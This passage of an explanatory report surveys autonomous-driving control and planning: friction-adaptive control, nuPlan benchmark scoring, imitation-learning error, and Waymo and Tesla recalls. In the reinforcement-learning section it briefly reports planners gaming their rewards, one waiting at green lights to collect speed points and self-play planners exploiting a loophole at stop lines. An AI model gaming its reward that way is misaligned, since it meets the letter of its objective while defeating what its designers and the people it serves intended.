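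Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee (2026), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction*, used a controller that predicts the car's motion without a neural network, by combining recorded manoeuvres that resemble the car's last few movements. They gave it recordings from a slippery and a grippy surface without telling it which surface the car was on. In simulation, its median prediction errors stayed within 1.5 times those of a controller with data from only the correct surface, compared with 2.2 to 3.4 times for a controller with data from only the wrong surface. The largest errors came when the car entered a manoeuvre or the friction changed, before its recent movements reflected the new grip.

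They also tested 1:18-scale cars, covering the tyres with a smooth film to reduce their grip. The cars with slippery tyres strayed 1.6 cm from the intended path when the recordings came from both kinds of tyre, and 3.0 cm when they came only from grippy tyres. The lowest friction coefficient in the simulations was 0.5, which is closer to a wet road than an icy one.

The table compares how far full-size cars, real or simulated, strayed from their intended paths.

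| Test | Surface | Physics-based model | Learned or data-driven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djeumou and colleagues, original tyres | Skidpad | 1.77 m | 0.40 m |
| Djeumou and colleagues, new tyres | Skidpad | 2.02 m | 0.27 m |
| Beerwerth and colleagues, main track | Simulated, friction 0.5 to 1.1 | 13.3 cm | 13.7 cm |
| Beerwerth and colleagues, unfamiliar track | Simulated, speed capped | 6.7 cm | 8.8 cm |
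| Spielberg, ice racing | Ice | No figure | Within 20 cm |

The first two rows are root-mean-square errors and the next two are medians, so these figures can be compared only within a row. The last figure comes from a slide heading and presumably refers to the distance from the intended path.

A small tracking error can also be misleading. On snow in the *VLM-CASE* experiments, the two controllers that usually failed had an average error of about 5 cm, against 20 cm for the one that completed every run. The failed runs ended as soon as the car left the lane, so those two averages covered mostly easy driving. In one part of Beerwerth and colleagues' simulation, the controller with data from the wrong surface tracked the path best. It overestimated the grip, which happened to offset its tendency to cut corners.

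### Capable, but proven on test tracks

In conditions that the training data covered well, the learned and data-driven models in these experiments generally did about as well as physics-based ones, and sometimes much better, so the results don't show that learned motion control is weak. Djeumou and colleagues' result is especially impressive because a sliding car is hard to control and they used only three minutes of data.

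The learned controllers failed mostly in conditions their training data didn't cover. Stanford University reported that Spielberg's 2019 network did poorly in conditions it hadn't experienced. When Beerwerth and colleagues moved their controller to a simulated Nürburgring and removed the speed cap, 68% of the planned speeds were above those in its training recordings, and it failed.

On a test track, engineers know the route, keep other traffic away and can record data on the same surface beforehand. A robotaxi may round a shaded bend and meet ice that no car has driven on that day. It could collect three minutes of data after a change to winter tyres, but it can't do that on each patch of ice before crossing it.

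Physics-based controllers also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the asphalt-tuned one did on snow, but they have the advantage that an engineer can find the friction value, see that it is too high for snow and lower it. The snow-tuned controller was slow but predictably cautious. A network that infers grip from recent movements may have no single value to inspect or reduce, so assessors would have to test it on many combinations of speed, surface and manoeuvre, including sudden changes of surface.

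A self-driving car can avoid much of this difficulty by driving slowly enough to stay well within the limits of its tyres' grip, where simple equations predict its motion accurately. This approach was enough for the controller that completed every snowy run in *VLM-CASE*. But the car must detect ice from a distance to slow down in time. If a car travelling at 50 km/h detects slippery ice only when its tyres begin to slide, it needs nearly 100 metres of clear road to stop.

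## Learned planners against hand-written rules: the nuPlan challenge

Most of the controllers in the snow and ice experiments followed a path set by researchers. On a real road, the planner has to choose the path and the speed. In 2023, the robotaxi company Motional ran the nuPlan challenge, a competition to compare different kinds of planner. Twenty-five teams entered. The winning team, from the University of Tübingen and Bosch, built its planner around a simple hand-written formula for following the car in front. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, argue that predicting a human driver's path and driving well are conflicting tasks, which engineers should handle separately.

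Learned planners have improved a lot since then, and some of the conclusions from 2023 no longer hold.

### Clean data from four cities

The nuPlan dataset contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The team that built it left out heavy rain and night driving because these conditions would have made the labels less accurate (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, *Towards learning-based planning*, 2024).

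Planners in the challenge received a list of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects that software had already extracted from the recordings, so they didn't have to interpret camera images. The software could use later frames as well as earlier ones, which made the list much more accurate than one a car could produce while driving.

The competition cut the recordings into 15-second scenarios of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. The planner received a map, a route and the objects' movements over the previous two seconds, and had to produce a path and speed for the next eight seconds.

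### Two ways to score a planner

In nuPlan's open-loop test, the car replays the human driver's movements whatever the planner decides. The scoring program compares the planner's output with where the driver went. An output counts as a miss if it is more than 6 metres off after 3 seconds, 8 metres after 5 seconds or 16 metres after 8 seconds. A planner scores zero for a scenario if more than 30% of its outputs are misses.

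In the closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planner's output. Other vehicles either replay the recording ("non-reactive") or respond to the car ("reactive"). Pedestrians and cyclists always replay the recording. The score for a scenario is

score = (product of the penalty factors) × (weighted average of the quality scores)

A penalty factor is 1 if nothing goes wrong. It drops to 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle, leaves the drivable area, or makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress. Hitting a traffic cone halves the score. The quality scores have weights of 5 for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, 5 for progress, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

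Suppose a car passes the collision-time and speed tests, makes 90% of the human's progress and brakes too sharply for the comfort test. It scores (5 + 4 + 4.5 + 0) / 16, or 0.84. Hitting a cone as well would halve the score to 0.42, and hitting a pedestrian would reduce it to 0.

A planner can score well in the open-loop test and fail the closed-loop one. Suppose a planner drifts to the right by 20 cm per second and never corrects it. Its output is only 1.6 metres off after 8 seconds, so in open loop it gets about 90% of the points for position. In closed loop, a car with 80 cm to spare on each side leaves its lane after four seconds.

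### How the winning planner works

The winners started from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the vehicle in front:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + vh + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap and Δv how fast the car is closing it. The desired gap s\* grows with speed. The *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) lists the values for the basic version: a minimum gap s₀ of 1 metre, a time gap h of 1.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration a of 1 metre per second squared and a deceleration b of 3 metres per second squared.

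Suppose a car with a target speed of 15 metres per second is travelling at 10, behind another car travelling at 8. The desired gap is 1 + 15 + 5.8, or about 22 metres. If the actual gap is 20 metres, the formula gives an acceleration of −0.38 metres per second squared, so the car brakes gently. If the gap is 50 metres, it gives +0.61 and the car speeds up.

By itself, the formula only follows the middle of the lane at one target speed. The winners' extended version, PDM-Closed, considers several options each time it plans:

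1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line as the basic path.
2. It forecasts where nearby road users will be, assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It creates 15 candidate trajectories by combining three positions (on the centre line, or 1 metre to either side) with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit.
4. It simulates the car following each candidate for four seconds.
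5. It scores the results for collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic, progress, time to collision and comfort.
6. It picks the candidate with the highest score, but makes an emergency stop if it expects even that one to end in a collision within two seconds.

The scoring in step 5 closely resembles the competition's own closed-loop score, so PDM-Closed was partly built to do well on this test. That is fair in a competition, but it makes its result weaker evidence about driving in general.

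The winning entry also had a learned part, a network that adjusted the far end of the trajectory. The adjustment made almost no difference to how the simulated car drove. In later tests on 1,118 scenarios, a similar combination scored 92.8 in non-reactive traffic and 92.1 in reactive traffic, both within a tenth of a point of PDM-Closed alone.

But the team probably would not have won without the learned part. The overall score was the average of the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores. In the winners' own tests, their entry scored 84, 93 and 92, an average of 90. With an open-loop score of 30, about what the plain driver model achieved, the average would have been 72, well below the fourth-placed team's 83.

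### What the scores showed

Karnchanachari and colleagues tested four basic planners themselves. The scores below are out of 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 22 | 32 | 37 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 30 | 73 | 76 |
| Raster planner (learned) | 52 | 47 | 46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 90 | 68 | 67 |

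UrbanDriver scored three times as high as the driver model in open loop but drove worse. Dauner and colleagues found the same pattern with GC-PGP, another learned planner, which scored 83 in open loop and 55 in reactive traffic.

They also built a deliberately limited network, PDM-Open. Its only inputs were the centre line of the route and the car's own movements over the past two seconds, with no information about other road users. In open loop it beat all the other planners they compared, but in closed loop it scored only about 54. A planner can evidently get most of the open-loop score by continuing along the lane at roughly its current speed, so a high score is little evidence that it would stop for a pedestrian.

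UrbanDriver's performance also depended on where its training data came from. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained one version only on data from Las Vegas. In reactive traffic, it scored 57 in Las Vegas, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

### How small errors add up

UrbanDriver and GC-PGP learned by imitation, so their mistakes can compound, as in the earlier example of a car drifting towards the kerb. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how large the accumulated error can get.

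Suppose the planner's choice differs from the expert's with probability e per step, measured in situations that the expert reached. Each bad step costs at most 1, and the drive lasts T steps. Compared with the expert,

extra cost ≤ eT²

The limit grows with T² because each of the T steps is another chance to make a mistake, and a single mistake can take the car into unfamiliar situations where every remaining step goes wrong. If e is 0.001 and T is 100, the limit is 0.001 × 100², or 10. At ten decisions a second, a planner that errs only once in a thousand steps on the expert's recordings could therefore make up to 10 bad steps, on average, in a ten-second drive.

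Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how training can reduce this. In their method, DAgger, the planner drives, an expert labels what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the planner trains on the old and new examples together. These steps are then repeated. If the planner now errs with probability e in situations that it reaches itself,

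extra cost ≤ ueT

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With u = 1 and the same e and T, the limit is 0.1 instead of 10. If the expert needs 20 steps to recover from a mistake, the limit rises to 2. If a mistake puts the car in front of a lorry and even an expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

These are worst-case limits, so they don't predict how often a real car will crash. A driver who drifts 5 cm to the right can usually steer back. The comparison also assumes the same error rate e in both cases, although a low e may be harder to achieve in the strange situations that a bad planner gets into.

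Later theory shows that compounding error is a real danger for imitation learning but isn't inevitable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the T² growth, even if it can query an expert. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation with a suitable training objective can achieve growth proportional to T, assuming that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers don't, and when the expert's behaviour varies, error can still grow with T² unless mistakes are recoverable.

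Engineers mostly do this kind of training in simulation because they can't safely let a half-trained planner make mistakes on public roads. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), researchers took an average learned planner and trained it further on its own closed-loop mistakes. In every nuPlan test, it then came first or second among the learned planners they compared.

### Copying the wrong cue

Imitation can also fail because the planner learns the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it may learn to brake only when the light is already on. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays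 off until the car brakes, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. When the networks drove, the one with past positions averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other. The results varied a lot between runs, but the network with the better test score did worse on every measure of driving.

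The same thing can happen with the car's speed. If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording has ten frames a second, the car stays stopped in 299 of the 300 frames. A planner that learns "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in 99.7% of those frames but never drives off. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this the inertia problem. It describes causal confusion as a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, because each known case has needed its own remedy or expensive help from an expert.

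More data won't necessarily help, since the dashboard light predicts braking just as well in a million recordings as in a thousand. It helps to add data in which the misleading cue appears without the real cause, or the reverse, or to train the planner on the results of its own choices.

### Learned planners catch up

The table shows later results on Val14, the set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used. Most of the figures come from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026). The PlanTF figures come from *G2DP* (2026).

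| Planner | Method | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best on this test | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | No figure | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive\* | Imitation plus rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
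| Mosaic | Imitation plus rules | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| Replay of the human driver | None | 93.5 | 80.3 |

The human driver scores low in reactive traffic because the simulated vehicles move differently from the real ones and the replayed car can't adjust to them. The low score therefore doesn't mean that people drive badly.

GIGAFLOW, a purely learned planner, beats the rule-based PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. Rule-based planners therefore no longer outperform purely learned ones in general, as they did when Karnchanachari and colleagues reported on the 2023 challenge. CaRL, another learned planner, comes close to PDM-Closed without the extra processing that they concluded learned planners need to drive in closed loop. Their finding that combinations of rules and learning work best still holds.

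Planners trained purely by imitation still score below hand-written rules, though only slightly in non-reactive traffic. FlowDrive trails PDM-Closed by 1.6 points in that setting and by nearly 7 when other vehicles react. We would expect this larger gap if these planners still do poorly in situations that the recordings don't contain.

On a harder set, Test14-hard, the imitation-trained Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed 76.0 to 65.1 in non-reactive traffic but loses 69.2 to 75.2 in reactive traffic. Look points out that researchers built this set from scenarios where PDM-Closed does poorly, so a lead over PDM-Closed there isn't a fair measure of learned planning. Look's rule-based planner, which uses a different method, scores 75.3 in non-reactive traffic and 79.3 in reactive traffic.

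The reactive test may favour rule-based planners, because its simulated vehicles also drive by the Intelligent Driver Model. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this could give a planner based on the same formula an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these vehicles with more realistic ones, and the rule-based planners scored lower.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, the planner trains on situations it has reached itself, which avoids the main cause of compounding error. The difficulty is designing the reward. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that an earlier planner sometimes learned to wait at green traffic lights. Its reward included points for being at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in that simulator stay red for long periods, so the planner could collect more points by waiting for the next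 red light than by driving on.

CaRL's reward has a simpler basis:

reward per step = (share of the route completed in that step) × (factors for minor faults) − (penalty for a serious one)

Speeding, for example, reduces the reward for that step. A collision ends the drive, so the planner earns nothing more. Since the whole route is worth only 100 points, waiting earns nothing. After 300 million training samples in CARLA, the simulator that Bosch also used to generate bad weather, CaRL scored 64 on a set of difficult routes, about twice its score after 10 million. A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, scored 73 on those routes, but it received the type of hazard from the simulator in advance.

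In self-play, many copies of a planner drive in the same simulated traffic and learn from each other's behaviour. GIGAFLOW learned this way without any human driving data. Its score of 93.8 is the strongest evidence in the table that a purely learned planner can outperform hand-written rules. The model isn't public, so outsiders can't easily examine the result.

Other groups haven't found GIGAFLOW's results easy to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners trained on similar ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The planners usually turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but they fell short of GIGAFLOW on other benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other vehicles to give way.

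Self-play naturally leads a planner to rely on others, because a planner that always meets copies of itself can learn habits that work only among copies. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. One remedy is to reward the planner for staying close to a model of human driving, which reintroduces some imitation.

### Unusual situations

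High averages on nuPlan come mostly from ordinary traffic. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it may have to wait behind an obstacle that a human driver would go round. An extension of nuPlan called interPlan tests such cases with 80 scenarios that include construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians.

All the planners do badly on it. In Le Large and colleagues' comparison, PDM-Closed scored 41, FlowDrive 37 and Diffusion Planner 25. PDM-Closed and the version of FlowDrive with added rules both scored zero when they had to get past crashed cars. The purely learned planners in this comparison didn't handle unusual situations better than rules did, although learned planners are supposed to.

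Mosaic scored 54 by combining PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*. At every step, each planner proposes a trajectory, a checker rejects any that it predicts will cause a collision, and the system follows the best remaining one. If both fail the check, the car brakes hard. In ordinary nuPlan traffic, each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Mosaic had 40 without the checker and 16 with it.

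Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 collisions. In ten, no planner could have avoided the collision, because the car started in an impossible position or the recording contained a false object. In two more, the other vehicle was really to blame. In the other four, the forecast or the object data was wrong. Val14 is therefore close to its limit as a test, and a one-point difference between the best planners is weak evidence of which is safer.

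### Rules on a learned model's perception

nuPlan can't show whether rules still work when the description of the scene contains errors, as it always does on the road. Look tested this with UniAD, an end-to-end model with distinct perception and planning parts. He kept its perception unchanged and replaced only its planner with 16 textbook methods in turn. The car drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from recordings of real streets and adds extra vehicles.

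Nine of the 16 textbook planners did better than UniAD's learned planner, and seven did worse. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner did so in 13, but the textbook planner had no advantage when other vehicles steered straight at the car.

This experiment partly separates planning mistakes from perception mistakes. UniAD's planner hit a vehicle in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. The other 151 are harder to interpret because the textbook planner could also have made mistakes.

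UniAD dates from 2023, and newer learned systems do better. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, slightly above the best textbook planner, although it also has its own perception. Look's results show that some learned planners still make avoidable mistakes, but not that rules are better than the best learned planners of 2026.

### NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and language models

Newer benchmarks test end-to-end systems, which receive camera images instead of a list of objects. NAVSIM is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing, since it simulates the planned trajectory but other traffic doesn't react. In Bench2Drive, the system drives in the CARLA simulator, and the simulation responds to its actions. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop test for end-to-end driving.

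Bench2Drive has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains the benchmark's main score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each fault, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian can still score 50, whereas it would score zero on nuPlan.

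Scores also depend on how researchers apply the scoring rules. The Hydra-NeXt planner scored 65.9 when driving too slowly counted as a fault and 73.9 when it was counted separately. *Comfortably Stuck* found that software details largely determine the benchmark's comfort score.

Many recent systems use large vision-language models, which may be able to interpret a flooded road or a police officer's gesture without many driving examples. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests one that also produces driving actions. A model that describes a hazard correctly may still respond badly, so *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests such models on both understanding and closed-loop driving. *RAD-LAD* (2026) combines a language-based planner with a new rule-based one that clearly outperforms PDM-Closed, so hand-written planners have also improved since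 2023.

### Planning in bad weather

None of the nuPlan scores measure how a planner would drive in fog or on ice. The planner receives an accurate list of objects, so it never has to slow down for poor visibility. The simulated car moves according to a simple model without tyre forces, so it can't skid.

Karnchanachari and colleagues tested UrbanDriver with small random errors in the position and size of each object. Its score in reactive traffic fell only from 67 to 64. But fog can hide a pedestrian completely, which is a different kind of error from misjudging their position or size.

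The main closed-loop benchmarks group their results by traffic situation, not weather. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, is an exception. It ran each of 76 simulated scenarios in three conditions: a clear day, a foggy dusk and a stormy night. Of the 228 resulting routes, 211 had valid results for all four systems compared. Across all conditions, a system that used cameras and lidar had the highest driving score, while SimLingo, which is based on a vision-language model, completed the most routes successfully.

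Repeating the same roadworks in different weather is a good design because it avoids the differences in traffic that distorted the weather comparisons on ACDC. However, the foggy scenes are also darker and the stormy ones take place at night, so the test can't separate the effect of weather from that of darkness. A driving score also doesn't separate mistakes in perception from mistakes in planning.

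## Wrong decisions in clear weather

The nuPlan planners made bad choices in unusual situations even when they had an accurate list of objects. Cars on real roads make similar mistakes. Since the autumn of 2025, American regulators have examined Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes or passed stopped school buses, and Teslas that ran red lights.

The official accounts of these cases don't list rain, fog or glare as a cause, but most of them don't describe the weather or the light. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, so some of the cars may have been driving in the dark.

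### Closed freeway lanes

Road crews usually close a lane with a line of cones. Where the limit is 65 mph (105 km/h), US federal guidance allows gaps of about 40 metres between cones along the closed stretch, so a car can easily drive between them. Even if a detector found every cone, the software could still fail to work out that the lane behind them is closed.

Waymo's cars made this kind of mistake repeatedly in 2026. The April and May events below come from the recall report 26E035, which NHTSA published. The later events come from a second recall, 26E086, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

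| Date in 2026 | Events | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software by 29 June |
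| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 cars | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Recalled 4,488 cars and stopped using freeways |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in October and November.

The company gave two possible reasons for the May events. The software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, but the company's wording doesn't show how many of the seven cars made each.

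A perception error and a planning error can produce the same behaviour, so a passenger or a police officer couldn't tell which had happened. Suppose a planner assigns a harm of 100 to entering a closed lane and 20 to staying behind a truck that is braking hard. It changes lanes if the estimated probability that the next lane is closed is below 20%. If perception reports a probability of 15% for a lane full of workers, the planner makes a reasonable choice from bad information. If perception correctly reports 90%, but engineers set the harm of entering a closed lane at only 10, the expected harm is 9 and the car changes lanes again.

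Waymo's June software was meant to correct both errors. It recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Eleven more events followed in the autumn, so the remedy was incomplete, but we can't tell whether it made such events rarer without the fleet's freeway mileage.

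### Passing the patrol cars

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, driving slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo tried to get past, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

The car probably detected the patrol cars as vehicles, since it tried to go around them, but it doesn't seem to have treated them as a barrier. Passing a slow vehicle is usually fine, and a planner trained on recorded driving would have few examples of traffic breaks because they are rare. A hand-written planner would make the same mistake if nobody had written a rule for traffic breaks.

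The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways five days later, on 11 November. The order covers testing and passenger service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

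Reports differ on when the latest of those entries happened. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites the DMV as saying three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts this event in the previous week, which would match the three cars listed for 9 November in Waymo's recall. These could be two groups of three cars or one group with conflicting dates. But KQED also puts the traffic break in the previous week, so its dates may be imprecise.

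By 17 November, Waymo had paused freeway driving everywhere. It had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The cars can still drive on ordinary streets.

### The two recalls of November 2026

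Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. The first, 26E086, is for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the error but doesn't make them better at recognising a closed lane. The restrictions that followed the flood recall had a similar limitation.

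The second recall, which followed a collision, concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

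The car probably stopped for the officer, lost sight of them and drove on. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there behind whatever was in the way, and that the instruction still applied. To do the same, the software has to store the last instruction and decide how long it remains valid. The car may move too early if the software drops the instruction as soon as the officer disappears, but could wait at the junction long after the officer has left if the software never drops it. Engineers could build that memory into the perception software or the planner, so the fault isn't clearly in either.

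### Stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Other drivers must generally stop while children get on or off. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta with nobody inside to take over stopped for a school bus, then drove round it. According to NHTSA, the car turned right to avoid the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it and continued down its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off.

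Waymo's explanation is unusually detailed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to two parts of the software:

1. An existing feature kept the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way.
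4. The car then drove on in order to stop blocking the bus, while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

In these cases the car had apparently recognised the school bus, since it had stopped or was stopping for it. Better sensors wouldn't have helped, because the car already had the information it needed to wait. A less important goal overrode the decision to wait.

In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then filed the recall on 10 December. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for the bus.

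Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If the fault occurred only that often, a test fleet driving 100,000 miles before the release would have had only an 8% chance of encountering it. The true rate was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. A simulation with many school-bus encounters would have been a much better test than ordinary driving.

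No collisions resulted, and Waymo points out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since a child can step out from behind the bus when a car is too close to stop.

### After the school-bus fix

The recall didn't end the violations. Austin's school district had already documented 19, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would.

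On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. The NTSB found that the car first stopped and sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

To a bystander, this would have looked like the old fault. A human agent made the immediate mistake, but the software contributed. It evidently could not determine with confidence whether the signals were active, and it relied on the agent's answer. Engineers could instead require the car to wait until its own sensors and software detect that the stop arm has folded away, whatever the agent says. But a car that misread an advertisement on a parked bus as a stop arm could then block the road indefinitely.

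Six vehicles passed that bus in total, so human drivers were making the same mistake. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the company's report gives no figure, so we can't compare people's rate with Waymo's.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March. In November, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 cars to check whether the fix was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total is not public, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

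The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty software was on the road for only about two months and the period since the update is much longer. If NHTSA had found 20 incidents in the 8 school weeks before the update and 30 in the 24 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had halved. Still, the recall was meant to make the cars wait, and some of them didn't. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

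### Teslas and red lights

NHTSA opened another investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. It concerns traffic violations rather than poor visibility. The agency started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some drivers reported that FSD had driven through a red light, or had stopped at one and then set off before it changed. Others reported that it had turned into an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or gone straight from a turn-only lane.

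By December 2025, NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations but hadn't reached a finding. It later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions. The count includes drivers' complaints, which are easy to file and hard to check, and omits cases where drivers took over in time and didn't report it. Neither 58 nor 80 gives a failure rate without the number of red lights that FSD approached.

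The car's screen shows the traffic lights that the software has detected, so it offers a clue to the cause. Some drivers said the screen showed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception error. If the screen shows red and the car drives on, the planner is a more likely cause. But the screen may not show exactly the information behind the decision.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA said Tesla had since taken action there. Repeated failures at one place suggest that something about the junction, such as the position of its lights, caused them, rather than chance. Tesla may have corrected a map, added training examples or written a special rule, but only the training examples would necessarily help at a similar junction elsewhere.

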